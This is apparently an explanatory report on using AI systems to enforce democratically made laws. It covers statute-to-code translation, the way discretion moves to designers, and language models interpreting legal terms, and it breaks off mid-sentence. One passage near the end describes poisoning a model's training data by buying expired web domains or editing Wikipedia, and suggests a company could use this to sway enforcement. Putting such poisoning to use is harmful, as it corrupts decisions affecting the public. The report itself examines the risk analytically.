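# Elected lawmakers, automated enforcers: using AI to apply laws rather than make them

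## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

In a representative democracy, an elected legislature makes the laws, and officials and courts apply them to particular people. Lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems could take over much of the work of applying laws while elected legislators go on debating and passing them. Software would do some or all of the enforcement, in the broad sense of everything that gives a law effect after it passes: detecting violations, choosing which cases to pursue, deciding them and imposing penalties.

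The proposal leaves contested questions of value, such as how far a town should slow its traffic to spare a few pedestrians, to legislators because voters can remove them. Applying the laws then looks like clerical work, which people do slowly, at some cost, and differently from one office to the next. A machine might do it more cheaply and treat identical cases identically. Most of the disagreement is about whether applying laws really is clerical.

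### How much the machine would do

The proposal has several versions, some stronger than others, and writers who predict or fear the stronger ones are easier to find than writers who recommend them.

In the mildest form, AI detects possible violations and people do everything else. Agencies already work this way. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on presidential power, gives the example of FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, whose algorithms screen 600 billion transactions a day. FBI algorithms rate thousands of daily calls to the bureau's tip line for threat level and credibility. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a US government inventory that listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch in April 2026, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot. The inventory covers every kind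 of use, so these totals give little idea of how much of the AI is used for enforcement.

A more ambitious form has AI decide routine cases. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on other computer systems with little supervision) that watch street cameras for traffic violations and issue citations without an official's involvement. On judging, Kolt quotes the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, "we should in principle accept it as a judge". Volokh's condition is demanding, but it does not limit the software to small cases.

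Writers on public administration have their own version of the idea. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) foresee a shift across ten layers of administration in *The Agentic State*, a white paper on AI agents in government. They are writing about AI that can "perceive, reason, and act with minimal human intervention" (quoted in The Living Library's *The Agentic State*). A third-party summary, *Vision Paper*, describes a permit agent told to approve 90% of construction applications within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. A zoning statute would not normally contain a 90% target. Whoever sets that target partly decides how strictly the standards are applied, and nothing in the example indicates that a legislature sets it.

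In the strongest version of the proposal, AI agents would do most of the executive's enforcement work. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, come closest to arguing for this, though with heavy reservations and about the executive's work in general, not only enforcement. They expect capable agents to be able to do many of the tasks civil servants now do. None of the three thinks AI should have no role in public administration, and some think its role "should be expansive" because it could ease many of the problems of the modern administrative state. The rest of their article is about the dangers. Kolt goes further and forecasts that agents may end up "independently deciding *which* laws to enforce, *how*, and *against whom*". An agent with that much freedom would no longer just be applying what a legislature decided.

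The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* reports the announcement, in which the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said of AI, "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time." Mondal, in *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, quotes him as adding that AI can run a series of actions "without human intervention". Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, reports that by late November 2026 the Cabinet had approved a strategy and 17 partners, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, had joined the shared platform on which federal bodies will run their agents. The prime minister spoke of services, decisions and efficiency, so it is an inference that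 the programme includes fines and inspections. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance-company executive quoted by Computer Weekly, thinks the 50% target is reachable if it counts simple, high-volume services in which AI assists, but he sees trust and accountability as constraints on fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

### AI that obeys the law and AI that enforces it

A related idea from AI safety concerns how to make AI itself safe. Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, claims that effective legal systems are the best way to do this. Some researchers want AI systems to learn human values by watching what people do. Johnston objects that people behave inconsistently and sometimes dangerously, and that nobody can inspect what a neural network learns from their behaviour. Statutes result from deliberation, anyone can read them, and legislatures can amend them as values change. Johnston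 concludes that AI systems should "do as we legislate, not as we do".

Johnston's proposal is mainly about AI obeying the law, and only implies that AI might enforce it. He remarks that language models are nearly capable of making appropriate legal decisions for humans as well as for AI systems, and that a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics (a robot may not injure a human being) might suit "robotic police". But he would begin by preserving the existing processes for enforcing and litigating law. The proposal's contribution to the idea of automated enforcement is the premise that democratically made law is the right place to record what people value, and that a machine should take its values from there.

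*Legal alignment* is the broader term for designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules and methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, justifies it partly by the legitimacy of the institutions that make law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that the law impose a broad range of duties on AI agents and require developers to build agents that rigorously obey them. An AI system that enforces the law may not obey the law itself. For example, a system that correctly fines every speeding driver could still be using photographs that the police had no right to take.

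### Montesquieu, Weber and Fuller

The separation of powers is the doctrine that different bodies should make the law, execute it and judge cases under it. Its classic statement is in Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Montesquieu thought a judge who could also legislate would hold arbitrary power over the life and liberty of citizens, so he wanted judges to be only the mouth that pronounces the words of the law. That description could almost be a specification for software. But Montesquieu also saw that such judges would sometimes have to pass sentences that were too harsh. His scheme is tolerable because it lets the upper house of the legislature soften them.

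The German sociologist Max Weber described the modern official in similar terms in *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber's bureaucrat applies general rules without regard to rank, friendship or sympathy, so citizens can predict how the state will treat them. Weber also discussed the image of the judge as an automaton that takes in files and fees and delivers a verdict. He noted that people angrily rejected this image, perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic justice would come close to it. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on Weber's view that officials are partly independent of their political leaders and that modern government depends on this independence. Software that simply obeys whoever commands it is impersonal but lacks that independence.

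Automated enforcement looks strongest by the standard of Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher. His book *The Morality of Law* (1964) lists eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law at all, such as keeping the rules secret or demanding the impossible. The last is a failure of congruence, in which officials announce one rule and act on another. A small example is a patrol officer ignoring a driver who does 58 km/h in a 50 zone. Fuller traced such failures to bribery, prejudice, indifference, the drive toward personal power and mistaken interpretation. A program does not take bribes or get bored, but it can embody a misreading of the statute, which it will then repeat in every case it handles.

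Rozenshtein imagines a US president who applies these ideas by using AI to enforce every law as fully as possible, and who claims to be "merely faithfully executing what Congress commanded". He adds that treating identical violations identically might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the system might also satisfy due process if it proved more accurate than human officials. He offers this as a warning, because he thinks Congress set its penalties assuming that officials would let minor cases go. The argument for such enforcement is still serious, and it relies only on the ordinary ideal of an executive that does what the legislature told it to do.

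The handover may also be unconstitutional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a registry of the acts each AI agent is allowed to take, treats this as an open question. Constitutions assign responsibilities to human actors, and they may not allow a government to pass core functions to autonomous systems that nobody can meaningfully oversee at scale.

### One speeding fine, step by step

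"Applying the law" covers several different jobs. Suppose a statute limits speed to 50 km/h in built-up areas, allows a fine of up to 200 euros, and excuses a driver who faces an emergency. A woman taking her feverish child to hospital drives past a camera at 58 km/h.

1. Translation: a programmer turns the statute into instructions that a machine can run. "Faster than 50" must become a measurement, either one reading or an average over some distance, with or without an allowance for the camera's error.
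2. Interpretation: somebody gives the open words a meaning. The road between two halves of a village may or may not be "built-up", and a child's fever may or may not be an "emergency".
3. Detection: the camera measures 58 km/h, and a second program reads the number plate.
4. Selection: the camera has recorded four hundred cars that week. The police can pursue them all, or only those above 60, or only drivers with earlier fines. A criterion of this kind is a selection rule.
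5. Decision: an official or a system finds that this driver broke this law, which means the right car, the right person at the wheel and no valid excuse.
6. Penalty: someone picks a sum between nothing and 200 euros.
7. Review: the driver objects and mentions the child, and a person or a court looks at the case again.

The legislature set the limit at 50, capped the fine and allowed an excuse for emergencies. It left others to decide the camera allowance, the boundary of the village, the selection rule, the meaning of "emergency" and the amount of the fine. A police officer at the roadside fills most of these gaps in half a minute without noticing, but a machine cannot run until someone has filled them or given it a way to do so.

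Descriptions of the technology tend to leave out translation and interpretation. Rozenshtein, for example, divides government AI into a pipeline of collection, analysis and execution. Those stages cover the camera, the sorting of cases and the issuing of fines reasonably well, but the pipeline starts after someone has decided what counts as a violation and stops before the driver objects.

### Three kinds of machine

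Who fills the gaps depends a good deal on the kind of system. In a hand-written rule program, a programmer writes out each condition, for example that a fine is issued if the speed exceeds 50 and the vehicle is not an ambulance. The same facts always produce the same result, and anyone who reads code can compare the program with the statute. The program also contains the programmer's own choices on whatever the statute left open. Kolt cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 remark that the programmer is "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver", which fits awkwardly with a scheme in which parliament was supposed to be the lawgiver.

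Developers train a statistical model on thousands of past cases, and it extracts patterns that it uses to score new ones. For instance, it might estimate how likely a smudged character on a license plate is to be a 7 or a 1, or which roads and drivers are likely to produce violations. The model need not contain any legal rule. If past patrols concentrated on one district, it can learn that speeding happens mostly there.

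Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text to generate replies to written prompts, and an agent is such a model with access to other computer systems. Officials could give an agent the statute, the photograph, the driver's letter and a connection to the fines database, and it could assess whether a fever is an emergency. Because of this ability, Johnston thinks governments may not need to rewrite their laws in a computable form. Using an agent also shifts interpretation from a programmer, whom people can question, to a model whose workings even its developers understand poorly. Kolt adds that most agents are likely to run on a handful of underlying models, so a quirk in one model would turn up in every agent built on it. Those agents would then make the same errors in applying the law.

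### When AI writes the law instead

Some governments are trying the reverse, using AI to help write the rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and speed up the issuing of legislation by up to 70%. *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, cites earlier cases. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written, which the councillor who introduced it did not disclose before the vote. Ohio began using AI in 2020 to prune its administrative code, and its lieutenant governor at the time claims that this removed 2.2 million words.

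According to the essay, AI is unlikely to deliver the promised speed, because laws are usually delayed by bargaining rather than drafting. Its larger concern is power. AI makes it easy to write special provisions for thousands of situations, and a favour to one interest can go unnoticed among them. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such provisions "microlegislation". They are also a problem for Johnston's claim that no minority, however powerful, can game the law for selfish ends. The Emirates have no directly elected legislators to keep control of the value choices, so the same hereditary rulers would direct both the AI drafting and the AI agents. The agent programme also extends to policy. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, lists strategy, foresight and policies among the programme's pillars.

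The US Department of Transportation is planning to draft regulations with AI, according to a January 2026 ProPublica report that Kolt cites in passing. Regulations are binding rules that a department writes under powers delegated by Congress, so this would be AI-assisted lawmaking inside the branch that enforces the result. Even without AI, American government does not divide neatly into elected officials who make the law and others who enforce it.

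More detailed drafting could also help separate making laws from applying them. *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, another essay on Schneier's site, predicts that legislators who use AI to write longer and more intricate statutes will reduce the executive's freedom to make policy. If the speeding statute defined the camera allowance and the emergencies, the enforcing system would have less to decide. But Kolt, drawing on Fuller's other requirements, warns that AI could produce rules faster than people can learn them, and that rules which adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires.

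*AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes a hypothetical world in which writing the law and enforcing it have merged. AI systems interpret the law and send each person instructions in real time, including how fast to drive to work. The legislature might enact a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", whose content is judged in each case, instead of a rule, such as a 50 km/h limit, whose content is fixed in advance. The system might then tell the woman with the feverish child that her limit tonight, on a wet road, is 43 km/h, and she would be fined for driving at 47. Every official involved could truthfully claim to have applied the statute, but no elected person would have chosen the number 43. Dividing the work between elected lawmakers and automated enforcers makes sense only if applying the law can be separated from making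 it.

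## Turning a statute into instructions a machine can run

Translating a statute into code is the first step in automated enforcement, so it is the first point where applying a law could turn into making one. Speed limits are a good test because few laws look easier to automate.

### From a sentence to a program

The programmer first lists the conditions in the sentence. The speeding statute has three: the road is in a built-up area, the car is going faster than 50, and the driver faces no emergency. The program also needs a default for emergencies. It can default to no emergency until the driver claims one, or it can hold every fine until somebody has ruled one out. Legislation tends to state a general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages later, which ordinary programming languages handle awkwardly. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language of the same name in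 which exceptions override general rules, much as they do in a tax statute.

Each condition then needs data. "Built-up area" becomes a boundary on a digital map, and "faster than 50" becomes a comparison with a number from a sensor. The sensor may not measure exactly what the law describes. Baseball's rulebook, for example, defines the strike zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees as he prepares to swing, but the automated system that now settles disputed calls in the American major leagues uses fixed percentages of his height. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of that system, calls this kind of mismatch "a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement".

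Someone then has to settle what the speeding statute does not specify, such as how long a car must exceed the limit and how many offences one driver can commit on a single trip. They also have to choose the size of the camera allowance, because a reading of 51 from a camera accurate to within 3 km/h does not prove that the car was above 50. Red-light cameras often have an allowance too. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) mentions a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes.

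Police may also want an allowance because they think a few km/h over the limit is not worth a fine. In the code, either allowance is a number added to 50, so a later reader may be unable to tell whether it came from an engineer's judgment about the camera's accuracy or an official's judgment about how strictly to enforce the limit.

### Ten readings and up to ten tickets

Suppose a sensor reports a car's speed once a second, and ten consecutive readings are 53, 57, 58, 56, 54, 53, 56, 58, 57 and 54 km/h, all above the limit. The number of tickets depends on the tolerance and on what counts as one violation.

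| Tolerance | One ticket per reading | One ticket per unbroken run of readings |
|---|---|---|
| None (above 50) | 10 | 1 |
| 5 km/h (above 55) | 6 | 2 |
| 10 km/h (above 60) | 0 | 0 |

At the statutory maximum of 200 euros a ticket, the driver owes from nothing to 2,000 euros. In the middle row, a more generous tolerance doubles the fine, because the readings dip below 55 halfway through and a program that counts runs records two offences where the stricter version recorded one. A sensor that reported ten times a second could turn the same ten seconds into a hundred tickets.

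The statute settles neither choice. Under its wording, one offence could be a single speed reading, a stretch of road or the whole trip. It sets the limit at 50 but leaves the tolerance open, because it doesn't specify how sure the state must be that a driver exceeded that limit. Courts have doctrines on when continuous conduct counts as one offence and how much proof a penalty needs, but a programmer who works only from the speeding statute will not find them.

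### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti reported an experiment on this problem in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), 52 programmers each wrote a program to find speeding violations in the same driving data and issue tickets for them. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to write their programs, using speeds from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on a real commute and a separate file of speed limits along the route.

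They worked in three groups. The first had to implement "the letter of the law". The second had to enforce its intent, which left room to tolerate minor infractions. The third received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, along with a spoken briefing on it.

According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor sample above the limit. Shay and colleagues found that the specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them. Some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, discovered that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The students also had to decide whether consecutive samples made one offence or many, and whether a longer violation was more serious.

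Part of that range comes from the design of the experiment, which gave all three groups the same speed limits but different instructions. Someone told to enforce the intent of the law ought to issue fewer tickets than someone told to enforce its letter, so the extremes do not show how much programmers with the same instructions would differ. The students also had no legal training, but training does not remove the problem. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites research in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they first agreed on the key terms. The third group's specification presumably had a similar effect, because someone had answered some of the open questions before the students began.

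According to Robohub, the researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could build in a back door for herself.

### Testing the program and keeping it up to date

Testing a program requires knowing the right answers. If the programmer misreads the statute and also writes the test cases, the program will pass them all despite the error. Bae's study avoids this by using records that other people produced. Korean law gives small and medium enterprises advantages in tax, finance and public procurement. Bae wrote a program that decides whether a company qualified as one on a given date, and compared its results with the status that listed companies had disclosed in 10,901 annual reports.

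The program agreed with the reports 83–86% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement came from provisions outside the main text of the law. In 2015 a new size test took effect, but a clause at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this clause raised agreement to 89–90%. The official consolidated text keeps such clauses at the end long after they expire, so whoever writes the program has to work out which still apply.

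Even this clause could be read in two ways, which differed on what happened to the companies after March 2018. The readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the companies' reports matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. Those matches are evidence of how companies applied the rule, but they do not settle which reading is correct, because companies can be wrong about the law.

An amended speed limit raises similar problems. If parliament lowers the limit from 50 to 30 km/h, starting on 1 March, the program still has to judge photographs taken before that date by the old limit. Somebody should also reconsider the 10 km/h tolerance, even though the amendment wouldn't mention it, because it was chosen for the old limit and would now let drivers exceed the limit by a third.

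### Language models as translators

Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these programs by hand, and the cost discouraged governments from encoding more than a few areas of law. Large language models can produce a draft in seconds, but their usefulness depends on how often the draft is right.

Older models sometimes produced code that did not run. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which a model from January 2024 used a nonexistent function in a warm-up exercise. Such errors do little harm because everybody notices them. The model then translated four legal statements into code, and three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong.

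By 2025, getting the code to run was mostly a solved problem. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports that nearly all the code GPT-4o wrote for the data-breach laws of 13 US states compiled. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law had valid syntax. But valid syntax means only that a computer can read the program. The program can still get the law wrong, for example by fining drivers who are under the speed limit instead of those over it.

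In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) tested whether GPT-5.1 could write decision rules from a law that give the same answers as rules experts wrote by hand. The experts' rules are used on a Dutch government website where people can find out whether they need a permit for something like a wind turbine. Graus gave the model the relevant articles of the law, the questions used in the official rules and the form of the answers. He then ran both versions on 13,080 combinations of facts, covering 58 sets of rules. On average, the model's version gave the official answer for 51–53% of the combinations, so if the official rules are correct, it was wrong nearly half the time.

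Results varied a lot around the average. GPT-5.1 had five attempts at each set of rules, with a different worked example in the prompt each time. If only the best attempt counts, 19 of the 58 sets matched the official version completely and 29 matched on at least 90% of combinations. A government without an official version to compare against would not know which attempt to keep. Looking at the program's structure would not help much either. For one set of rules on wind turbine noise, the generated version had nearly the same structure as the official one but agreed with it on only 30% of combinations.

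These numbers probably make the technology look worse than it now is. Graus switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and weighted strange combinations of facts the same as common ones. Newer models with reasoning turned on may make far fewer mistakes. But they may still have to choose between defensible readings of a statute, and Vernie and Grabmair's work is relevant to that problem.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models translate ten provisions of EU law into trees of "and" and "or" conditions. They then used a solver, a program that searches systematically through logical possibilities, to look for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs of trees that overlapped enough to compare, about half gave different answers in at least one case. The models saw only the text of each provision,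 without the guidelines and court decisions a lawyer would consult, so the test may be harsher than real use.

Some of the disagreements were plain mistakes. One model, for example, treated a rule about who has to prove something as an extra condition for a contract term to be unfair. One of the more interesting disagreements concerned a scenario in which a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system, and four others allowed it. The split came from an exception for law enforcement, whose wording the European Commission and civil-society groups also read differently. A government that relied on a single model would have taken a side in this dispute without knowing it existed. Vernie and Grabmair also point out that comparing models doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

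Tax forms are easier to turn into code, since somebody can check the number in every box. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a loop that writes code for a form, runs it on test returns with known values in each box, and corrects the code. Such a loop can remove many errors, but it can only check the code against answers that people supply. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a conventional program can execute rules with complete consistency once they are written, but it is still an open question whether a language model can reliably write rules that capture what the legislature meant.

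### The discretion moves to the designers

The officials who meet the public no longer make these choices. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), a study of Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Caseworkers had once considered individual files, but as computers took over the routine decisions, discretion moved to the lawyers, policy staff and IT specialists who designed the systems. Hartzog gave the practical reason when he spoke to Ars Technica about speeding: with automated enforcement, "you have to be able to predict different circumstances."

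Unelected patrol officers have always let some drivers go, so doing the same does not by itself make the designers lawmakers. But an officer who ignores a car at 58 km/h decides one case, and the next officer may decide differently. A programmer who sets the threshold at 60 decides in advance for every driver in the country, which is much closer to what a legislature does. This is also an improvement in one respect because, if somebody checks, a single number is easier to find and correct than the habits of a thousand officers.

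*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes a case in Colorado where nobody caught coding errors soon enough. In 2004 the state introduced a computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. Over the next two and a half years programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. An American agency that wants to change its rules normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments. The programmers had in effect changed the rules without doing either, and the people who lost their benefits had no published text of the new rules to consult.

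The Colorado rules contradicted the law, so once someone found them, a court could order the state to stop using them. The speeding statute permits either one ticket or ten, so the choice between them is harder to challenge. Designers therefore have more lasting power when they fill gaps like this one than when they contradict the law by mistake.

Such a choice can affect election results as well as fines. Bae cites a 2026 study by Coppola of Italian electoral law, in which applying competing readings of the law to the 2022 results changed which deputies were elected. Whoever encodes that law could therefore help decide who becomes a lawmaker.

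Private companies make some of these decisions too. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented their experiment, the law professor Harry Surden said that TurboTax, a program Americans use to prepare their tax returns, contains many judgments about tax law that the tax authority accepts more or less without question. The experimenters cautioned against outsourcing the coding of laws, because details that look minor need a decision from someone with rule-making authority.

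### Publishing the law as code

One response is to make the programming public through "rules as code", which means publishing or rewriting legislation as a program that a computer can run. The idea dates back to at least 1986, when a group of computer scientists turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. In more ambitious versions, lawyers, policy officials and programmers draft the text and the code together, as New Zealand officials tried in 2018, so that a question like "one ticket or ten?" comes up while the bill can still change. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) cites the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky's 2017 argument that putting proposed legislation into logical terms can prevent unintended ambiguity.

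Most governments write the code after the law has passed. France's tax authority has to turn about 3,500 pages of tax code into an amount due for each taxpayer. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) explains that the authority's program depends on a custom language from 1990, which outside researchers had to reverse-engineer to help modernise the system. By the time a programmer finds a gap in the statute, parliament has moved on to other work, so the programmer has to fill the gap or find someone who will.

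Whether or not publication answers the complaint about unelected lawmakers, it helps people find mistakes. An error in existing software for French family benefits came to light only when researchers encoded the rules independently in Catala. Later accounts disagree about where the error was. *Closing the Loop* places it in the benefits agency's own system, whereas Bae describes it as a rule missing from OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits.

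Readers of published code may miss a great deal. The designers of Catala wrote a piece of American tax law in their language, planted a bug in the code, and showed it to lawyers. After a short course, seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of them spotted the bug. The designers found this encouraging, since the lawyers were French and had had about two hours' training. The result is less encouraging for a scheme that relies on members of parliament, most of whom have no such training, to check the programmers' work.

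If parliament also enacts the code, a threshold of 60 has the same authority as the limit of 50, so the programmer has not made law. This is a good answer for the choices that legislators understood when they voted, but they would be approving the programmer's other choices without knowing it. Their time might be better spent reviewing the code's consequences in ordinary language. Vernie and Grabmair's method already turns logical disagreements into short factual scenarios for legal experts. Legislators could use a similar scenario to decide whether ten seconds at about 55 km/h should result in one fine, ten or none.

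Legislators can settle such detailed questions when they want to. The EU's rules for tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers work, divide the day into calendar minutes and count a minute as driving if the minutes just before and after it both count as driving. But this level of detail does not guarantee sensible results. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects mathematical flaws in European traffic rules and warns that some of them could have gone unnoticed even if the legislators had written in something close to code.

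Some legal rules cannot be written as code. German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they do enough of them, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast that it will do enough if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae could encode the minimum numbers, but someone has to judge in each case whether the doubts are justified and substantial.

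## Applying statutory words that can be read in more than one way

Ordinary words can be as hard to apply as "justified substantial doubts". In a 1958 article, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's debatable whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called a word's settled meaning its core and the debatable cases its penumbra.

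Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why a dictionary does not settle the marginal cases. Legislators who ban vehicles from a park are thinking of cars and want peace there. They have not considered whether they would give up some of that peace for children who like electric toy cars. When a child turns up with one, somebody has to weigh the quiet against the child's fun. An enforcement system makes that choice for the legislature whether it fines the parents or lets them off.

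Fuller had already replied to Hart's article in 1958 with the example of a working army truck from the Second World War that some patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the ban covers it. Fuller concluded that people read even plain words with a purpose in mind. If he was right, a program that only matches objects to the word "vehicle" can make mistakes even in Hart's core cases. Still, park wardens deal with many more cars than memorials, so Hart's distinction remains useful for most of an enforcement agency's work.

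The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges make law in hard cases. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he argued that a judge should look for the reading that fits the existing law and puts it in its best moral light, and that this reading is already the law. On both Hart's theory and Dworkin's, a machine that settles marginal cases does more than clerical work. For Hart it makes a little law each time, while for Dworkin it only applies the law but has to make moral judgments to do so. Kolt is closer to Hart, and counts AI agents that interpret law among the "producers" of law.

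### Words left open on purpose

The ambiguity about the toy car is an accident of drafting, but a legislature that enacts a standard leaves the question open deliberately. The most common standard is reasonableness. As Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco explain in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), American law requires a grocery store to take reasonable care in cleaning up a spill, rather than setting a fixed limit such as three minutes. Finding out how long the average store takes does not settle what is reasonable, because the average store may be too slow.

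A legislature that writes "reasonable" into a law accepts that others will decide what the word means. The legislators who wrote most of today's standards expected officials, judges and juries to decide, so their acceptance doesn't imply that they would have agreed to a language model chosen by the enforcing agency.

Better technology might not reduce how much statutes leave open to interpretation. Fagan and Levmore (2019) argue that law rarely has the huge data sets that AI learns well from, and that where the data are poor, rules deserve less trust and should be replaced by standards. Following that advice would leave the enforcing system with more to decide.

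### Who settles the marginal case

Park wardens and judges have always decided borderline cases, and no legislature could answer them all in advance. If deciding such cases disqualified AI enforcers, it would disqualify human ones too. This reply to Hart's problem is correct, but it doesn't settle who should make these small choices or who can correct them.

A trial judge's interpretation of a statute can be appealed. The higher court then publishes its own interpretation, which legislators can overturn by amending the statute. An AI model's interpretation, like a threshold set by a programmer, applies everywhere at once, and perhaps no one has written it down.

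American judges are wary of handing over this work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court that learned of a trial judge's use of AI from a newspaper interview and repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has a narrower worry. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, he asked for "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case is evenly balanced.

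An agency could meet part of this concern by asking its model whether the ban covers each of two hundred imaginary vehicles before issuing any fines, publishing the answers, and letting the town council or a court overrule them. People would then know more about what the ban covers than they do now, when they have to guess how a warden will interpret it. But the published answers are useful only if the model keeps giving the same answers afterward.

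### From prompt to reading

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) uses the term "generative interpretation" for having a large language model, instead of a judge, interpret a legal text. In the best-known experiment by a sitting judge, in 2024, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer did not decide the case, but Newsom found it helpful. He had once thought it ludicrous to use such models to interpret legal texts, but he now called himself "a pretty firm 'maybe'". Kieffaber (2025) compares the effect of Newsom's opinion on lawyers to the effect on chess players of Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue.

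Suppose a town uses a model to enforce the park ban. A camera records a nine-year-old riding an electric scooter, and the town's software assembles a prompt containing instructions, the text of the ban, a description of the facts, and the question whether the ban covers this scooter. The model breaks this text into short units and computes how likely each possible next unit is, based on patterns from its training. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Newer models often generate many intermediate steps before the answer. The software then searches the answer for a "yes" or a "no" and issues a fine if it finds a "yes".

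The result also depends on things other than the ban and the scooter, such as how the software picks among likely words. Suppose the model gives "yes" a 60% probability and "no" 40%. If the software always picks the likelier word, a thousand children on identical scooters all get fines. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 600 get fines and 400 do not. The setting therefore determines whether the town fines about 400 of the children, though an engineer could easily take it for a purely technical choice.

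The result also depends on the system's instructions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the method of interpretation among the decisions designers have to make. They can tell a system to follow a law's text or its purpose. The scooter is probably a vehicle under the text, but a system that follows the purpose may exempt a quiet scooter because it may not disturb anyone. Judges have argued about these methods for generations, and whoever writes the prompt chooses between them.

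The result also depends on the model's training, because its associations with the word "vehicle" come from its training text and the developer's later adjustments. A new version of the model could therefore change the effect of the ban without any vote. Outsiders may also be able to influence training. A panellist quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* described Google research in which spending about $60 on expired web domains, or making some edits to Slovak Wikipedia, was enough to plant a false fact in a model's output. A scooter company might find this less expensive than lobbying. Rizner, writing about contracts in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment", and the description also fits a town's choice between two suppliers.

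### Accuracy where the law is settled

Experiments that use models as judges have measured how accurately they answer settled questions, how consistent their answers are when the wording changes, and whether they depart from the law for a sympathetic party. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The best evidence on accuracy is *Silicon Formalism* (2026), by Posner and Shivam Saran. They repeated an experiment in which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had asked 61 American federal judges to decide which state's law governed an imaginary car accident. Klerman and Spamann varied where the accident happened, which party seemed more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, while South Dakota has a standard that favors the state with the most significant relationship to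 the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.

The judges followed the law in 52% of cases, about as often as a coin would have. GPT-5 followed it every time, in both courts. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results for the other models:

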